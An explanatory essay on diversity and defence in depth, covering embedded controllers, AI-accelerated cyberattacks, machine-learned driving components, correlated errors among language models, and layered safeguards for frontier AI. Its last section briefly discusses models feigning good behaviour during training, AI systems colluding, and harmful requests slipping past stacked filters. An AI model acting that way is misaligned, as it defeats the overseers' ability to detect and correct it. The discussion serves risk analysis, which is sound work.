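Safety and security can also conflict inside a single machine. *Diversity for Safety and Security in Embedded Systems* (Gashi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2014) considers a controller with two diverse channels, either of which can put the machine into a safe state. The second channel helps prevent accidents, but if both channels contain the same secret, such as a valuable design, an attacker can steal it from either one. Each added channel lowers the risk of an accident but raises the risk of theft, so the total risk is smallest at some particular number of channels.

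For example, suppose that the machine needs protection once a year, that each channel has an independent 1 in 10 chance of failing when needed, and that an accident costs £10 million. Each channel also has a 2 per cent chance a year of leaking the same secret, worth £1 million. The expected yearly loss is about £1.02 million with one channel, £140,000 with two, £69,000 with three and £79,000 with four. Three channels are best here, but fewer would be better if the secret were valuable enough.

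An attacker can also rely on an ordinary fault to cause an accident. If someone secretly disables one of two channels, the machine seems normal but has lost its redundancy, and the next fault in the other channel causes the accident. Regular tests of each channel would find the disabled one, as they would find a hidden hardware failure.

A diverse backup can widen the attack surface, the places where an attacker could try to get in. Menon and Vidalis explain that different components come through different supply chains, and someone could tamper with any of those chains. They also describe conflicts over how people run the system.

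| Decision | What safety usually favours | What security usually favours |
|---|---|---|
| Installing an update | Checking the changed system again first | Closing the hole quickly |
| Handling a compromised unit | Bringing the wider system to a safe state first | Isolating the unit at once |
| Stopping an incident | Ending the harm as soon as possible | Sometimes letting it continue, to learn about the attacker |
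| Reporting a weakness | Telling everyone who might have the same problem | Limiting details until others have protected themselves |

Isolating a compromised pump controller stops the intruder from going further, but may also stop the cooling. Designers can avoid some of this conflict by deciding beforehand how the pump will run without its network connection.

Menon and Vidalis propose using defence in depth to settle such conflicts. When engineers favour one side, they add a layer to protect the other. For example, a plant that cannot update a safety computer until the next shutdown could put it in its own zone and filter everything that enters. The proposal is sensible, but Menon and Vidalis left a case study for later work, and engineers would need to check the added filter for harmful side effects, as they would any other new layer.

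### Layers that only slow an attacker

Many security layers only delay intruders, so their value depends on how defenders use the time. In *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security*, Gregoire argues that the fences, doors and walls around a reactor are not independent levels of defence, because they all help detect or delay intruders and depend on someone responding.

Suppose a site has an alarmed fence, a door that takes four minutes to break and a vault that takes six, and guards arrive eight minutes after an alarm. If the fence alarm works, the intruders need ten more minutes and the guards arrive in time. If it fails and the first alarm comes when the door breaks, the intruders need only six more minutes and the guards arrive too late. A single failed alarm can therefore let the intruders succeed even if the door and vault hold for as long as they were designed to.

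Delay also depends on how fast the attacker works, and artificial intelligence has changed that. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that the company's researchers called "strikingly capable at computer security tasks" in Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. Anthropic at first gave access only to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws. Restricting one model gave limited protection because, according to Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026), a rival model already on general sale was comparably capable, and another company had reproduced the published results with smaller, cheaper models.

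*Claude Mythos Is Redefining the Cyberthreat Landscape*, from ISACA, an association of IT professionals, puts the time needed to exploit a new flaw at hours, down from days or weeks. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity* concludes that, in a layered defence, protections that work by making an attack slow and tedious fail against a machine that does not tire, while barriers that block an attack outright still hold.

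Designers can sort layers into barriers, which stop an attacker, and delays, which only slow one down. A long random key is a barrier because trying every possibility would take too long even for a machine millions of times faster. An obscure program that few people have examined is only a delay. Segmentation is a barrier where two zones have no connection, but where a filter separates them, it is only as secure as the filter's software.

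Diversity mostly delays attackers. Two different products force an attacker to find two flaws, which protects the defender only as long as flaws are hard to find. If AI cuts the work of each search a hundredfold, breaking into two products takes far less work than breaking into one did before. The second product still doubles the attacker's work and protects against faulty updates and other accidents.

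The evidence on attacks against well-defended networks is less clear. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos could not reliably attack hardened networks on its own in tests by the British government's AI Security Institute. This suggests that well-built layers of defence still worked. But the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks, which layers are meant to stop. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, cites a British government estimate that AI's cyber capabilities double every four months. At that rate they would have doubled twice by December 2026, so the April result is weak evidence about current models.

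Defenders can use the same models. Anthropic's *Defend at the pace threats now demand* reports that a single release of Mozilla's Firefox browser fixed 271 hidden bugs found with Mythos Preview. That was more than 20 times Mozilla's monthly average, and some of the bugs had survived decades of human review. A benefit of monoculture is that one fix protects every copy of the program, but only after users install the update.

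Faster attacks push software makers to send updates to every machine at once, which is how one faulty CrowdStrike file crashed 8.5 million computers. Testing the file on a small group of machines for an hour would probably have exposed the fault, and an hour's delay adds little risk if attackers need several hours to exploit a flaw. If attackers come to need only minutes, makers will have to choose for each update between the risk of a faulty repair and the risk of a late one.

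## Systems with machine-learned components

Each time engineers improve a machine-learned component, they risk adding a new fault, as software makers do when they rush out a repair. Such a component gets its behaviour from examples instead of rules a programmer wrote. To make one that finds pedestrians in camera images, engineers collect labelled pictures and run a training program, which adjusts the component's internal numbers until it labels most of the pictures correctly.

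Diversity and defence in depth are both harder to apply to machine-learned components. Engineers normally judge a channel against its specification, but nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like, including people in costumes, on crutches or half hidden behind a van. Engineers can count a pedestrian detector's mistakes on test images, but they can't find the fault behind those mistakes by reading its millions of parameters. Because a detector's mistakes depend on its training examples, two companies that work independently but train on similar images may produce detectors that miss the same people. A second learned component may therefore add little protection, whether it runs in parallel with the first or serves as a later layer of defence.

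### The TIGARS golf cart

The TIGARS project on self-driving vehicles dates from 2020 and its neural networks are now outdated, but designers still face the problems it ran into. Bloomfield and colleagues worked with a Yamaha golf cart that was meant to serve as a taxi on private land. A neural network recognised vehicles and people in the camera image. The cart measured their distance through two channels: a stereo camera, which compares two views of the same scene, and a lidar, which times the reflections of laser pulses. Because the two use different physical effects, glare that spoils the camera's reading need not affect the lidar's.

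The cart had no third channel to settle disagreements by a vote, so the designers gave the lidar's distance precedence as long as the network had detected a vehicle, and used the stereo camera as a check. Bloomfield and colleagues accepted that this weakens the benefit of diversity. The loss is smaller if a disagreement stops the cart, because either channel can then protect it, though there are more false alarms. If a disagreement only produces a warning, the cart in effect relies on the lidar alone.

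Laboratory tests exposed other weaknesses. The engineers ran the cart on rollers in front of a panel printed with the back of a car, and the network often labelled the panel "bed", probably because of the white space around the picture. Distance readings varied so much that the cart sometimes braked for an object at a safe distance, and a single brake command always brought it to a complete stop. The lidar also served as a safety monitor for the camera's blind spot, but it missed some obstacles there or measured their distance badly. A fully virtual simulation of the same cart had shown only one of these problems, the scattered distance readings.

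### Retraining can remove one channel's cover for another

TIGARS also found that a neural network can improve on average and still get worse on particular cases. Bloomfield and colleagues used records of computer network traffic, not driving data, to train a neural network to classify sessions as clean or as attacks, then retrained it with twice as much data. On the same 170,603 test sessions, accuracy rose from 97.7 to 99 per cent, but the retrained network misclassified 784 sessions that the earlier version had got right. Bloomfield and colleagues called these "regression faults".

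Nearly half of the retrained network's mistakes were new. They made up less than half of one per cent of the test cases, but at 99 per cent accuracy the network made only about 1,700 mistakes in all.

New mistakes matter most when another channel depends on the old behaviour. Suppose, for illustration, that a car has a camera-based neural network and a lidar, either of which can apply the brakes, and engineers test them on 100,000 obstacles.

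| | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 2,300 | 500 | 10 |
| After retraining | 1,000 | 500 | 200 |

The camera network now misses fewer than half as many obstacles as before, but the car fails to brake twenty times as often. The lidar has not changed. The camera used to detect nearly all the obstacles that the lidar missed, and now it misses 200 of them.

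Bloomfield and colleagues raised this possibility for a camera and a lidar but did not test it. If regression faults fell at random, they would do little harm, since only about 4 in 784 would coincide with the misses of a lidar that misses 1 obstacle in 200. Retraining could do more harm by making the network worse at a whole class of object that the lidar also tends to miss, such as dark cars at night. An average score can't reveal this. Engineers would have to record the cases in which the lidar failed and test each new version of the camera network on them. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of learned systems that predict how their surroundings will change, similarly recommends checking before each update whether the assumptions behind the other safeguards still hold.

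Retraining also weakens the safety evidence gathered from a system's use. Bloomfield and colleagues cite an estimate that self-driving cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, for mileage alone to demonstrate their safety. If a retrained network can fail where the old one did not, miles driven by the old version are weaker evidence that the new one is safe.

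Learned components do have one advantage for designers who want diversity, because their outputs can show which cases are difficult, something nobody knows in ordinary software. A network that sorts cases into two classes gives each a score between 0 and 1, and a score near the middle marks a case that is hard for that network. Bloomfield and colleagues trained one network on half of the data and a second only on the cases that the first had scored near the middle. In use, the second network took over when the first gave such a score, and a third could follow in the same way. This form of tailored diversity brought significant benefits on the network traffic data. It does not help when the first network gives a wrong answer with a score near 0 or 1, because the case never reaches the second.

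### Guard the component or make it trustworthy

There are two broad strategies for building a safe system from components like these. The first, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) defend in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, is to trust the learned component as little as possible. Traditional assurance requires engineers to understand almost completely how a critical component behaves, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning. They therefore recommend treating the component as a black box and surrounding it with simpler guards that check or limit what it does. If a guard consists of conventional software, engineers can assure it by conventional means, which is the reasoning behind pairing a complex channel with one that may be perfect.

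Bloomfield and Rushby call the alternative the "trustworthy" perspective, in which engineers try to assure the learned component itself. They later attacked it more directly in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), arguing that language models contain huge numbers of individually rare defects, so further training is bound to leave some behind. They consider it intractable to "align" opaque systems, meaning to make them reliably follow human intentions. Conventional software can check some AI-generated answers, for example whether a proposed timetable puts two classes in one room at the same time. For other properties, such as bias, engineers can run several copies of the model on slightly different inputs and compare the results. Bloomfield and Rushby want regulators to encourage or require external monitoring, diversity, partitioning and fail-safe mechanisms in high-risk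 uses.

A guard needs a rule for what counts as unsafe, and general-purpose models are hardest to guard because their tasks are open-ended. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that correct results are not easy to specify or check when a model writes letters, does research or handles customers. A model may also cause harm by doing exactly what its user asked.

That difficulty is the best argument for the other strategy. Training affects everything a model does, including how it behaves in situations nobody thought to build a guard for. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for responses that human raters prefer. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, explain that RLHF is appealing because harmless behaviour becomes more likely if raters consistently reward it. RLHF also makes the model more useful, so companies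 have a commercial reason to pay for it.

A more radical proposal is Scientist AI, from Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. They want to build a system that explains observations and answers questions, stating how uncertain it is, but pursues no goals of its own. They hope it could also guard other AI systems. This would combine the two strategies, because a guard that is itself a learned component has to be trustworthy. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in 2024 that some systems, including self-driving cars, need guards that use machine learning to perceive their surroundings, and that such systems need a mixture of both approaches.

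### Guards for self-driving cars

Automatic emergency braking is the simplest safeguard for a machine-learned driving system. It brakes only when the driver, human or computer, has failed to slow down, so it is a separate layer of defence rather than an alternative driving system.

In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Bloomfield and Rushby use the crash to show what can go wrong when software merges the readings of several sensors. The car's cameras, radar and lidar detected the woman more than five seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and made a new prediction of her path. The diverse sensors all fed this one piece of software, which became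 a single point of failure. The car also had the manufacturer's own emergency braking, but Uber disabled this whenever its own computer was driving.

Other guards check the learned driver's decisions against fixed rules. Two examples are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the company Mobileye, and the Safety Force Field, from Nvidia. RSS includes a formula for a safe following distance. It assumes that the car in front brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind keeps accelerating until it reacts and then brakes more gently. Suppose both travel at 20 metres per second and the driver behind takes half a second to react:

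- The car behind accelerates at 2 metres per second squared for that half second, covering about 10 metres, then brakes at 4 and covers another 55.
- The car in front brakes at 8 and stops after 25 metres.
- The safe gap is the difference, about 40 metres.

Engineers can check this arithmetic completely, but Bloomfield and Rushby point out that both guards rely on the main system's model of the world. If the learned perception places the car in front 45 metres away when it is really 30, the guard uses the wrong distance and does not detect the error. Such a guard protects against bad decisions but not against bad perception, even if the formula is proven correct.

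According to *Towards Safe World Models*, safeguards should have partly independent observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted sensor, map or learned component doesn't defeat them all. RSS has its own rules but relies on the main system's observations. The Uber car's emergency braking had no authority to act. A better guard would have its own sensors and a simpler task than the main system, such as detecting whether anything solid is in the way without identifying it. If even that task requires machine learning, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a learned guard that is diverse from the main software. The protection this gives depends on whether separately trained components make the same mistakes.

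### Do language models make the same mistakes?

The best evidence on whether different machine-learned systems make the same errors comes from language models, because many companies have built them and researchers can put the same questions to all of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one set of tests, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. In a larger set with 349 models, they did so 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent at random.

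Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more on their errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

Some of this agreement comes from the questions themselves. If a question has one tempting wrong answer and two obviously wrong ones, people would agree on their errors too. The agreement is still a problem for anyone who uses one model to check another, because a checker that makes the same error will mark the wrong answer correct. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

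Shared errors also limit the benefit of voting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent, but majority voting could not identify which one. Coding agents did gain from voting when they repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment, so the benefit of voting depends on the task and on how evenly matched the models are.

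#### Why pairs do not reveal what a group will do

Designers who want several models to back one another up usually measure the correlation between pairs. Chen (2026) proved in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that pairwise correlation is not enough. For example, suppose there are four equally common kinds of question, and three models fail as follows.

| Kind of question | Models that fail in group 1 | Models that fail in group 2 |
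|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both groups, each model fails on half of the questions and any two fail together on a quarter, as they would if they failed independently. But the three models in group 1 never all fail on the same question, while those in group 2 all fail together on a quarter of the questions.

Chen then tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2 per cent, about two and a half times the rate that a standard statistical model predicts from the pairwise correlations. With only 17 cases, the true rate could plausibly lie between 3 and 8 per cent. Some of the 17 may also reflect errors in the marking key, which would make every good model appear to fail. Still, the excess of shared failures is consistent with other evidence that some problems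 are hard for all models. Chen concluded that combining models rarely beats the best single one unless there is a good way to tell which model to trust on each question.

#### Accuracy or diversity

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how much a checker from a different family of models helps. They had 15 models judge whether statements were true and counted how often two models both accepted a false one. If the models accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

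P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

This is the Littlewood–Miller formula with the covariance written out. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false statement fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With a second way of reading the models' judgements, this rate was slightly higher for pairs from different families than for pairs from the same family.

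The formula explains why the gain was small. The table uses two equally accurate models and the correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured.

| Error rate of each model | Both wrong, ρ = 0.36 | Both wrong, ρ = 0.26 | Both wrong if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.8% | 8.2% | 4% |
| 10% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.036% | 0.026% | 0.0001% |

At an error rate of 20 per cent, halving each model's errors reduces joint failures much more than pairing models from different families. For very accurate models, nearly all of the remaining risk of joint failure comes from correlation, and lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 removes only about a quarter of that risk. A designer who needs an extremely low rate of joint failure would have to bring the correlation close to zero, which mixing families did not do.

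Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave each model two statements of which exactly one is true, for example that one number is smaller than another and that it is larger. Two models that accept both statements must share an error. But two models that accept the false statement and reject the true one look as consistent as two models that are right, so the test gives only a minimum for shared error. It is least informative about models that rarely contradict themselves.

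### Layered safeguards for large AI models

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for applying defence in depth to the most advanced AI systems. It recommended several independent measures for each important category of safety work. One of its examples is a B-52 bomber that broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961 and released two nuclear bombs. The break-up and fall disabled three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb, and a single low-voltage switch prevented a detonation. The paper uses the case to argue for more layers, but the case supports independent layers equally well, since one accident disabled three of the four.

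Dung and Mai note that OpenAI lists defence in depth as a core principle of its safety approach, and that Google DeepMind cites it in its plans against misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI, also calls it a core principle of risk management. The report describes systems that combine a safety-trained model with filters on user inputs and model outputs, and other monitors. These count as successive layers in the nuclear sense, because the model's refusal matters only if the input filter misses a request, and the output filter matters only if the model complies.

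The report finds that developers have made progress but that attackers still often succeed, and that the evidence is stronger for some safeguards than for others. Several layers presumably still do better than a single safeguard. But when the filters are language models, the measurements by Kim and by Gorbett give a reason not to multiply their miss rates to estimate how often an attack gets past all of them. If developers trained the model and both filters on similar examples, a harmful request in an unusual form could get past all three for the same reason.

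#### Whether alignment methods fail together

Dung and Mai asked the same question about the training methods. They start with ten methods that each fail with a probability of 0.1. The probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, and 0.1 if they are perfectly correlated.

To judge which case is nearer the truth, they compared seven methods. Besides RLHF and Scientist AI, these are:

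- AI feedback, in which another AI replaces the human raters and applies written principles.
- Weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model.
- Debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Representation engineering, which finds and alters a model's internal representation of concepts such as honesty.
- Iterated amplification, in which a human splits hard tasks among weaker AIs and trains a stronger one on the results.

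The table shows which methods they judged each of seven conditions would undermine.

| Condition | Methods it undermines | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will not pay the extra cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| Abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to feign good behaviour | RLHF, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
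| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Narrow training on bad examples causes broad misbehaviour | RLHF, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging an answer is no easier than producing it | RLHF, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI | |

RLHF, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training require the fewest resources to apply, but they share almost all their weaknesses. Using all three therefore adds much less protection than using three methods with different weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, because only the last condition makes both fail.

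Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on judgement rather than experiments. Some of the judgements are shaky. For instance, Dung and Mai credit iterated amplification with resisting deception and collusion, but say elsewhere that systems trained this way may be prone to both. A gap in the table also doesn't show that one technique would make up for another's failure. Collusion can't undermine representation engineering, because that method doesn't rely on several AIs, but representation engineering might still fail to catch two debaters who colluded.

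All seven methods shape the model before anyone uses it, so combining them strengthens one layer without adding a later one. Dung and Mai deliberately left out monitoring and governance, which can act after training has failed, but consider them promising parts of a fuller defence. They recommend that research on training methods prioritise methods whose weaknesses differ from those of existing ones, often even if the new methods fail more frequently.
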